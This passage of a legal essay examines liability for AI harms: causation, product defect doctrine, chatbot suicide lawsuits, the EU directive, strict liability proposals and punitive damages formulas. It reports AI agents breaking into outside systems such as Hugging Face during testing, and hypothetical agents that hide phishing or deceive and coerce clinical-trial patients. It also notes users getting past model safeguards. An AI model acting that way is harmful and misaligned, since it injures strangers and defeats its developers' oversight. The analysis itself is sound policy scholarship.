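Safety promises can also lead to liability without proof of negligence. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded safety claims about harmful products (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The suits also cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa's includes a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents.

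### Causation and damage

A plaintiff who proves carelessness must still show that the harm would probably not have happened without it, which is hard when a system behaves partly at random. Suppose a carelessly tested agent wipes a stranger's files in 4 of every 100,000 tasks, and proper testing would have reduced this to 3. Carelessness then accounts for a quarter of the accidents, but no victim can show that theirs is probably among them, so the developer pays nobody. If proper testing would have reduced the rate to 1, carelessness accounts for three quarters of the accidents, and every victim can meet the standard. Courts have faced the same problem with toxic chemicals, and some ask for evidence that exposure at least doubled the risk.

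Plaintiffs will seldom have such rates. They would need to run the old model many times, with and without the missing safeguard, and the developer may have withdrawn that model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model in the Wan case, from its consumer app the day after she died. Chat logs at least preserve exactly what the model told the user. A victim of AI-assisted theft may have no record at all, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that someone whose bank login has been stolen may never learn that AI was involved.

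Human choices further complicate causation. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the chain of causation, though with exceptions, and OpenAI's defence in the suicide cases relies partly on what the users did. The strength of that defence can depend on whose death a suit concerns. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. A state case concerns her death and a federal case concerns his. Adams had no part in the conversations, so nobody can blame her for misusing the product. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the federal case until the state case was decided, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve every issue, as the Daily Journal (2026) reports.

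Finally, the victim must have suffered a loss that the law compensates. An agent that reaches a hospital's network but damages nothing has created a serious risk, but the hospital may have little to claim in negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that some harms to society, such as interference in an election, are hard to treat as injury or property damage that any one person can sue over.

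### When an AI system is a product

American product liability law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in a bottle. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so it affects every unit. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk. Most AI claims concern design or warnings, because a harmful answer usually comes from the same weights as every other answer.

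Product liability law developed around physical goods. As of 2024, courts that had considered software had mostly held that it was not a product unless it was part of a physical one (van der Merwe et al., 2024). Ramakrishnan (2026) found that no state court had clearly resolved the question. In October 2026, OpenAI argued in the Florida State University cases that ChatGPT cannot be a product, much less a defective one, according to Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026).

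States use different tests for a defective design. California has two. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design. For a chatbot, the alternative might be a model that ends a conversation about suicide methods, but the plaintiff would have to show that this change would have helped prevent the injury without making the chatbot much less useful to other users.

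The consumer expectations test can also be hard to apply to a product known to be unpredictable. People expect a chatbot to make mistakes, but few expect it to coach a teenager towards suicide, so the test works well for such extreme behaviour. It works less well for an agent that deletes a database while fixing a bug, because most consumers have no settled idea of how safe such an agent should be.

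Liability for failure to warn depends on what the developer knew or could have known. A notice that a model "can make mistakes" warns users of ordinary errors, but gives them little reason to expect that safeguards may weaken during a long conversation. If the developer knows this, a general notice may not be enough. If nobody could have discovered the risk, the developer had nothing specific to warn about. A warning to users also does little to protect a stranger whom the system injures.

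Product liability has limits even where a court accepts that AI is a product. Ramakrishnan points out that it requires commercial sale or distribution, so it would not cover internal use, stolen weights or many open-weight releases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own evaluation rather than in a product it had put on the market, so negligence would be the more natural claim.

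### *Garcia* and *Raine*

The first important American ruling on these questions came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself following months of conversations with the app's characters. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed.

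The judge treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because its design mainly affects what it tells people. It is easier to apply to an agent that deletes files, because the harm comes from an action. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

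The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Her ruling did not establish that the app was defective or that it caused the boy's death, and it does not bind other courts. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and four related cases, so no appeal court will review the product ruling.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They claim wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They argue in part that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that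 they rely on the consumer expectations test. OpenAI denies liability and attributes the harm, to the extent that it had any single cause, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT.

It looks hard for OpenAI to argue that a teenager confiding in a chatbot was "unforeseeable use", since the company had published guidance on how its models should handle talk of suicide. Causation may be a better defence. The company could argue that Adam was already at serious risk and that a different response might not have saved him. Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, may help it less. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that the law does not apply because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT's output.

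In February 2026 a California court ordered that *Raine* and similar suits proceed together in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy counts 12 cases. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, written by an organisation that represents plaintiffs, says the court found common questions of law and fact. Coordination lets one judge manage the cases before trial but does not decide who is right. Lawyers filed four more suits in October and expect them to join. No court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI is liable for Adam's death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the families were still contesting the issue in late 2026.

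### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle for the whole country whether AI systems count as products. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define them as products and create a federal claim against developers for careless design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or supplying a system in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition.

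A deployer would take on a developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue, and companies could not use contract terms to waive the rights the bill creates. Foreign developers would need an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. States could keep or pass stronger protections.

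The bill would remove OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a product, but plaintiffs would still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and had not become law by early December 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### The European rules from December 2026

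The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, includes software in its definition of a product. Its preamble mentions AI systems and covers software that people use over the internet. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, although a substantial update can count as a new product. Free and open-source software falls outside the new rules only if the developer supplies it outside a commercial activity.

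A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, cybersecurity requirements and the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. A manufacturer is also liable for a defect caused by its own later update, or by its failure to provide a safety update while the product was still under its control. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as a manufacturer. That could include a firm that removes the refusals from an open-weight model and republishes it.

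The directive changes how a claimant proves a case. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Litigants in many European countries lack the broad disclosure rights that American litigants already have. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective.

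The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. This second presumption resembles the rule that Ramakrishnan wants American courts to adopt in negligence cases. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

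The third change matters most for AI. The court must presume a defect, causation or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but doing so means explaining its own model, which it may not fully understand.

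Manufacturers still have an important defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test is objective, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance if accessible research had already revealed the problem. The test also covers knowledge that emerges after release, for as long as the manufacturer controls the product. A developer that hosts its model may therefore lose the defence if researchers discover a flaw a year after release and the developer does not fix it.

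For an unpredictable model, the success of this defence depends on how a court describes the defect, just as foreseeability does in American negligence law. The defence fails if the court describes the defect as the known tendency of agents to pursue harmless goals by harmful means, but is more likely to succeed if the court describes it as one obscure failure that no available test could have revealed. Member states can also exclude the defence in some circumstances, so the outcome may differ between countries.

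The directive protects only natural persons. It covers death, personal injury including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim did not use professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss or damage to property used only for professional purposes. If an AI agent wipes a company's customer records, the company cannot claim under the directive and must rely on national law, which usually means proving fault.

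The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed and later withdrew, would have made claims based on fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence, and could have presumed a breach of duty if they refused. If a claimant proved that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent the damage, and that the system's output had caused the damage, courts could also have presumed that the breach led to the output, provided this was reasonably likely.

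This presumption would have covered the link between a company's carelessness and what the system did, which is the hardest step to prove with a model. Businesses and people suing a deployer could have used it, and it could have applied to financial loss where national law compensates it. Without the directive, the company with the wiped records has to prove that link under the rules its national court applies.

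## Liability without fault for dangerous activities

Under strict liability, a company whose records were wiped by an AI agent would have to prove that the agent caused its loss, but not that anyone was careless. American courts already apply this rule to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting, because some risk remains however careful the operator is. No American court appears to have applied it to AI on this basis. Several scholars want courts or legislatures to do so, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published a model bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophes caused by AI.

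### Two versions of the test

The test for which activities carry liability without fault comes from the Restatements of Torts, which bind a court only if it adopts them. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Sykes, 2007) quotes section 520 of the second Restatement (1977), which lists six factors: the degree of risk, the likely size of the harm, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place, and whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers. Courts weigh the factors together. Maine's highest court adopted the second Restatement's test in *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting*, in which a family blamed nearby blasting for damage to their property (Open Casebook).

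Section 20 of the third Restatement (2010) instead sets two conditions, quoted in *Strict Liability*, a Lewis & Clark Law School class handout. The activity must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when all actors take reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The handout's example is a farmer who burns straw on his fields. Even with every reasonable precaution, about 10% of such fires escape, and those that do usually cause substantial damage. A neighbour whose barn burns down may be unable to show that the farmer was careless, but could still win if the court finds this kind of burning uncommon.

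Even a plaintiff who passes the test may not recover everything. The third Restatement's rule covers only physical harm, and a plaintiff's own carelessness reduces the award, so a suing company that had ignored a known security hole could recover less. The second Restatement limits liability to the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. If a court treated frontier models as abnormally dangerous because they could help someone build a biological weapon, the family of a user who died by suicide could not rely on that ruling.

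### Training, internal use and release

The six factors give different answers for different things a developer does with a model.

| Factor | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of risk | Low while the model only processes data, higher once it practises with tools | Real, since agents have broken into outside systems | Depends largely on users |
| Size of harm | Small unless the model gets out or someone steals it | Potentially great, though known break-ins did limited damage | Potentially great, through weapons or attacks on infrastructure |
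| Risk that care cannot eliminate | Isolation should remove most of it | Unknown | Likely, because some users get past safeguards |
| Uncommon activity | Yes, at the frontier | Yes, for unreleased models | Doubtful |
| Unsuitable place | Rarely relevant | Relevant if the agent can reach the internet | Rarely relevant |
| Danger outweighs value | Disputed | Disputed | Hard to show for a widely useful model |

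Common usage is a serious obstacle to strict liability for released models. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, thinks training and deploying frontier models is clearly uncommon because it takes enormous computing power. This argument works for training but less well for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, because the commentary to section 20 treats an activity that reaches most homes, such as electricity or gas distribution, as common even where one company does it all. Ramakrishnan adds that the argument will weaken as more developers build models with dangerous abilities.

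Under the common usage rule, a dangerous activity can escape strict liability because many people do it, which is odd. Shavell (2018), a critic of the rule, found that only the United States limits strict liability this way. In states that follow the second Restatement, however, common usage is only one factor, so a court could still impose strict liability if the danger were grave enough.

Misuse by third parties is an even bigger obstacle. The third Restatement's test is based on the risk that remains when all actors take reasonable care, and a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital is not taking care. Read literally, the test therefore excludes a danger that developers' own safety policies treat as one of the most serious. The second Restatement is a little more favourable to victims. According to vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016), someone who carries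 on an abnormally dangerous activity remains liable even if another person's negligent or reckless conduct caused the harm, but the Restatement leaves open whether this also applies to intentional acts.

Courts are reluctant to apply strict liability once a dangerous object has left its maker's hands, which also counts against applying it to the release of model weights. According to the third Restatement's commentary, improper use of guns is dangerous, but selling them is not. vLex's *Causes of Action Under § 519 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts* (2016) describes a 2005 ruling in which a federal court in Nebraska held that such strict liability claims apply to activities and not to products. A plaintiff can plausibly call hosting a model an activity, because the developer runs every copy itself, but publishing the weights looks more like selling a gun.

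Internal use fits the test best because the developer runs the agent, no outside user intervenes, and the victim may be a stranger. The physical-harm requirement would still defeat many claims, since a typical computer break-in exposes data without injuring anyone or damaging equipment.

Weil accepts that a court applying the existing doctrine's test mechanically would probably not impose strict liability. He thinks the risk of catastrophe is probably "highly significant" even with reasonable care, but expects that point to be controversial. He also says that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be a substantial innovation, but argues that courts should take that step because it serves the doctrine's purpose.

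### The case for dropping proof of fault

Weil's main argument in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) is that victims may be unable to prove negligence when an AI agent harms them. In Weil's example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this so well that a careful user would not notice. To win in negligence, the victims must identify a specific precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented the theft. There may be no such precaution, because nobody yet knows how to make models reliably safe.

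Under fault-based liability, following standard practice could protect a developer that knows standard practice is inadequate. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a company that does all the usual testing before releasing a model, although its engineers know that the safeguards are unlikely to hold. If someone gets past them and runs a huge internet scam, he thinks the company would probably not be liable. Under strict liability it would have to pay, which would give it a reason to look for better safeguards or delay the release. Unlike customers, strangers harmed by a model cannot influence the company by taking their business elsewhere.

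The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) overstates the difficulty of proving negligence when it calls this an "impossible burden" in cases where the relevant decisions took place inside a few laboratories. American plaintiffs can demand internal documents once a case gets far enough, and Ramakrishnan notes that the first suits over chatbot deaths already make specific allegations. The Raine family, for example, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Searching for evidence of fault can also expose dangerous practices to the public, although Ramakrishnan would not make victims of an obvious malfunction pay for that search.

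His proposed inference of negligence from a clear malfunction would help the phishing victims, but the developer could still defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care. Weil would make the developer pay anyway. They disagree about who should bear the loss when a careful company's agent does something terrible. A company that profits from running the agent has a weaker claim to avoid that loss than a user who could not have known or a stranger who gained nothing.

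Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, would apply a limited version of his idea. The developer would be liable if the victim proved that the system's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any firm that modified the system intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. For torts that depend on state of mind, the court would presume that the system had the state of mind the court would infer from similar human conduct, unless the defendant rebutted that presumption. The bill had not become law when Weil described it in June 2025.

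After the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, Porcaro argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) that developers' own descriptions of their models fit the traditional idea of an ultrahazardous activity, an older term for an abnormally dangerous one. Developers say that their models are quickly getting better at exploiting security flaws and that safeguards are bound to be imperfect. Under strict liability, judges and juries would not have to decipher new research to decide what reasonable care requires. Porcaro suggests that strict liability might also make the company hosting a model and the person using it jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the full amount from either.

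Porcaro's main example supports strict liability less than it first appears. He describes OpenAI testing an advanced model with few safeguards, causing at least four breaches, and not realising for nearly a week that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Those facts suggest carelessness, which negligence already covers. The argument for strict liability needs evidence of break-ins that happen despite good containment, like the farmer's fires that escape despite every precaution. Nobody has measured how often AI agents cause such break-ins. Porcaro also concedes that the physical-harm requirement is an obstacle to claims over data theft, but he thinks courts could stretch the doctrine, particularly where a cyberattack has physical effects, or state legislatures could change it.

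### The model bill of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a template for state legislatures. If enacted, it would declare developing, training and releasing a frontier model abnormally dangerous, so a court would not have to apply either Restatement test.

The bill covers organisations that develop, maintain or control a frontier model and have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, a figure legislators could change. There is no revenue threshold. The model must be able to perform tasks in at least two domains of human thought, such as language and planning, and be capable of causing catastrophic harm. Parent companies and affiliates count as developers if they manage how models are built or released, but passive investors do not. Independent deployers, cloud hosts, distributors, toolmakers, users and accredited universities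 are exempt, although they remain liable under other laws.

Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, property damage above $1 billion, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over 12 months across all of a developer's models. This makes the bill broader than its title suggests. For example, a chatbot that 300 million people used for health advice would reach the threshold if it caused one death per three million users in a year, even if its advice also saved many more lives. But an agent that killed one person or wiped one company's records would usually fall outside the bill.

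All frontier developers in the "chain of development" would be jointly and severally liable, and one that paid the whole award could recover contributions from the others according to how much of the harm each had caused. The chain includes the developer of an earlier model from which the harmful one was derived, even by distillation. A developer whose model a rival had distilled without permission could therefore face a claim for harm caused by the rival's model, unless the developer's contribution was too remote.

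Under the bill, the developer of an open-weight model would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or derivative for five years after release. Suppose a small firm removed a model's refusals and someone used the modified model in a catastrophic attack. The bill would exempt the small firm because it had never done a large enough training run, and the original developer would owe the full amount. Victims could still sue the small firm for negligence, but it might have little money.

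Developers could not argue in their defence that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design, or that it had intentions of its own. This goes somewhat further than California's ban on the autonomy defence. Evidence of careful testing would not help either, because liability would not depend on fault. A developer could still dispute that its model caused the harm or that the harm reached the threshold. The bill has no safe harbour. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) had earlier proposed one, under which strict joint liability would be the default for highly general, capable and autonomous systems, but ordinary fault rules would apply to developers that qualified for an exemption.

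Victims could sue under the bill, individually or as a class, within six years of discovering the injury. Contracts could not waive their rights or shift a developer's liability to its customers. A state attorney general could seek up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if critical infrastructure was involved. Someone injured early in a year of scattered accidents would have no claim under the bill until enough other people had been hurt.

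### Misuse and benefits to other people

Ramakrishnan's first objection to strict liability concerns misuse. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack into a crypto wallet and empty it. A rule that made developers pay for every harmful use would make this developer liable, a result he thinks virtually every court would reject. A general-purpose model also has so many possible misuses that a developer would struggle to foresee or insure against them. He also rejects the view that developers should owe nothing for misuse, and would use negligence law to decide which failures to prevent it were unreasonable.

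Ramakrishnan sees no clear way to limit strict liability to especially dangerous abilities, as its supporters might propose. An agent that can attack a power grid by itself is more dangerous than one that finds flaws in complex code, which is more dangerous than one that finds flaws in simple code. These are differences of degree, and he argues that a court drawing the line would make the same judgments as in a negligence case. The model bill largely avoids this difficulty by basing strict liability on the amount of harm, but this means a developer learns only after the harm which uses of its model carried strict liability.

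His second objection is that developers capture only part of the benefit their models create. Suppose a release would earn a developer $50 million before any damages and give others $200 million in benefits that it could not charge for. Even with reasonable care, the release would carry a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident, an expected harm of $100 million. Society would gain $150 million on average, but under strict liability the developer would expect to lose $50 million, so it would not release the model. If the benefit to others were only $20 million, society would expect to lose $30 million, and strict liability would rightly discourage the release.

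In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), a case about a dangerous machine, an English judge gave the traditional reply that if the profits from using the machine would not pay for the damage, the public was better off without it. That is right only if the profits roughly match the benefits to society. Ramakrishnan gives the example of vaccines. Manufacturers' liability probably drove some off the market or kept them in short supply, despite their great value to society.

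Shavell and Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits that developers can't capture. In the example, a $200 million subsidy would make releasing the model worthwhile. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change what the model does for each user. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used information about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine to harm themselves, it would still have a reason to make the model refuse such questions too often. Only a subsidy for particular answers in particular circumstances would correct this, and no government could easily run one.

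Ramakrishnan concludes from this that negligence is better than general strict liability, and probably better than strict liability for dangerous abilities too, because courts can narrow the developer's duty where liability would suppress such benefits. He also thinks strict liability can give a company worse incentives than negligence when the company could not pay the damages. The objection about refusals is persuasive for public chatbots but hardly applies to a developer's own agents. A developer that had to pay for break-ins by its agents during its own tests might do less research, but it would have no reason to make its public model less helpful.

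### Whether a court would question the release itself

A standard economic argument for strict liability is that it makes people consider how much of a risky activity they do, as well as how carefully they do it. A truck driver who takes a longer route for the scenery adds a little risk for pedestrians, but few courts would call the detour negligent. Under strict liability, the driver would have to consider whether the view was worth the extra risk.

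Ramakrishnan quotes a July 2026 manuscript in which Weil applies this to AI. Weil argues that negligence law has "no purchase" when nobody can predict or prevent a model's dangerous behaviour with current science, because a court can't name a reasonable precaution that the developer omitted. The court would not ask whether developing such a model was worthwhile.

Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that a developer could not escape liability by pleading that its model was unpredictable, because a court can treat the decision to release an unreasonably dangerous model as careless in itself. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan adds that pleading unpredictability would invite punitive damages. He found no case in which an AI developer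 had tried this defence. Developers instead argue that they took reasonable precautions.

Ramakrishnan is right that negligence law can apply to a decision to release a model, but that doesn't fully answer Weil. A drug that is too harmful for anyone is an easier case than a model that helps millions of people and occasionally does something terrible. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that courts sometimes dismiss claims that it was careless to make a product at all. The defence developers actually use is that they tested carefully, and Weil expects it to succeed. Resolving the dispute would require a case in which a developer followed every accepted practice and its model still did serious damage, and no court appears to have decided one.

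### The effect on useful development

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to relying on liability for frontier models at all. It describes AI as a platform technology, like electricity, whose suppliers generally do not pay when customers misuse it. It warns that any liability regime for frontier development would probably become strict liability in practice, and would endanger American companies' AI development.

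The comparison with electricity works for misuse by customers, but the same work accepts that a power company should pay if it maintains its lines badly and they start a fire. An agent that escapes from its developer's test environment is more like a failing power line than a customer's misuse of electricity. The comparison therefore does little to excuse a developer for harm caused by its own agents, though it supports liability for negligence as much as strict liability.

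Weil responds to the wider worry by arguing that companies and their customers will keep paying for AI whose benefits exceed its risks, so strict liability should slow only the projects whose expected harm comes close to their benefits. This argument would be convincing if developers captured most of the benefits, but Ramakrishnan denies that they do. Weil accepts that developers would still underfund safety research because it is a public good, and that strict rules in one place could push companies to move elsewhere.

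*Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (Logue, 2026) proposes making businesses pay without proof of fault only in some fields, depending on what kind of risk remains after reasonable care, who can reduce it and who can insure it. AI financial advice fails this test because a market crash would hurt many clients at once, and no adviser could prevent or insure against it. Break-ins by a developer's own agents seem better suited to liability without fault, since the developer is best placed to prevent them and an insurer could cover a modest loss. The catastrophes in the model bill would be much harder to insure.

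## Harm larger than the company can pay for

A court can order a company to pay more than it has, but victims can collect only what the company has and what its insurance covers. Shareholders usually lose no more than they invested. A defendant that cannot pay the full damages a court could award is called judgment-proof. Steven Shavell's 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem* showed that such a defendant has too little reason to take care, too much reason to take up risky activities, and less reason to buy liability insurance.

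Suppose a developer with a market value of $20 billion plans a release that has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can't lose more than $20 billion, so its expected loss is $200 million. A safeguard that cost $300 million and halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500 million but the developer's expected loss by only $100 million. The developer would be better off without it, even if a court were certain to hold the developer liable. Victims might also collect less than $20 billion, because the developer's market value depends on future business that a catastrophe could end.

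Ramakrishnan sees this as a reason to prefer negligence to strict liability, because under a negligence rule a developer that takes reasonable care can avoid liability and keep its assets. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion, and it can choose from three safety regimes. The table shows what each regime costs under strict liability, along with the cost of doing nothing.

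| Safety regime | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Price plus developer's expected loss | Price plus total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability the developer picks the basic regime, although the comprehensive one is best for society. Under negligence, if courts accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million on it and owe no damages, which is less than the $60 million the basic regime would cost it. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime. On his own figures that incentive is too weak, because the comprehensive regime would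 cost the developer $200 million, compared with $60 million for the basic one. Negligence helps when reasonable care is cheap compared with what the company has to lose.

### Punitive damages after a smaller accident

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes charging the company for the catastrophic risk earlier, while it can still pay. He would use punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, normally to punish outrageous conduct. He imagines an AI agent that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug, can't recruit enough patients honestly, and deceives or coerces people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the agent was safe, and a more patient agent might have behaved well until it had a chance to do far more damage.

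Weil gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive damages, S, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm that the developer could not in practice compensate. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages and CT is all the compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct, so CP ÷ CT is the plaintiff's share of that harm. EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable harms. A patient deceived by an agent would get more than someone hurt by an ordinary software bug, because precautions against deception would do more to reduce the catastrophic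 risk.

For the developer worth $20 billion, N is $800 million, the part of the $1 billion expected harm that it could not pay. Suppose the clinical trial causes $40 million of harm, including $2 million to one patient. Her injury is typical, so EP ÷ EA is 1. Her punitive damages are $800 million × 2 ÷ 40, or $40 million, and the patients together receive $800 million in punitive damages. The developer now faces the full $1 billion, so the $300 million safeguard is worth buying.

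That calculation assumes that the smaller accident was certain to happen. If it had only a 10% chance, the expected compensable harm was $4 million, so the patient should receive $400 million and the whole group $8 billion. Weil suggests that courts can estimate CT from the harm the system has actually done. In this example, that would cut the developer's expected punitive damages from $800 million to $80 million, because it would pay nothing in the 90% of cases where the smaller accident didn't happen. To set the right deterrent, a court would also have to estimate the chance of that accident.

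N is much harder to estimate. Weil proposes that evaluators consider each route to a catastrophe, estimate the chance that the model could carry it out and the chance that it would if able, and multiply the two. For example, a 20% chance that a model could shut down a national power grid and a 5% chance that it would do so if able give a risk of 1%. The estimate should reflect only what a reasonable developer would have known when it trained or released the model. If another expert replaced the 5% with 0.05%, the award would fall by a factor of 100. Weil accepts that there may be no single correct value and would let juries choose within the range of reasonable estimates, but nobody can reliably measure how likely a model is to attempt something it has never done.

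The US Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on $1 million of compensation and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The patient's award is 20 times her compensation if the accident was certain and 200 times if it had a 10% chance. Weil could point to *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Court upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that the potential harm in such cases was harm to the plaintiff, and held that juries may not punish a defendant directly for injuring people outside the case. Nearly all the harm in N would fall on such people.

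Weil's plan would also need courts to award punitive damages without malice or recklessness, which current law usually requires. A state legislature could drop that requirement, but it could not overrule the Supreme Court on due process. The legislature might do better to make developers pay the state a fee for the risk, though it would still need an estimate of N.

Even if a court accepted the formula, the developer might be unable to pay. Weil gives the example of a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If each of eight billion lives counts for $10 million, N is $80 billion, four times what the example developer is worth. Weil also acknowledges that the reach of punitive damages depends on how many smaller accidents occur for every uninsurable catastrophe. If there are 1,000, punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but if there are only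 ten, the limit is ten times that loss. If such accidents turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring government approval before release, as for new drugs.

Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, so he wants the formula to put heavy weight on how closely each injury is tied to the larger risk, though this makes the award depend most on the numbers that are hardest to prove.

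### Insurance and what insurers exclude

A legislature could instead require developers to buy liability insurance. Weil's framework includes such a requirement, which rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. If the example developer had to insure the whole $100 billion, a premium that just covered the risk would be $1 billion. An insurer that could verify the $300 million safeguard would reduce the premium to $500 million, so the developer would buy the safeguard. If the insurer could not tell careful developers from careless ones, it would charge them the same, and insurance would weaken deterrence because the developer would no longer risk losing its own $20 billion.

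Nobody sells anything close to $100 billion of insurance cover for one AI company. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Adding $300 million to what the example developer could pay would raise its expected loss by only $3 million. Requiring developers to buy as much insurance as the market offers would help the victims of ordinary accidents but hardly affect a developer's decision about catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute's model bill contains no insurance or asset requirement, so a developer with little money could owe billions that it could not pay.

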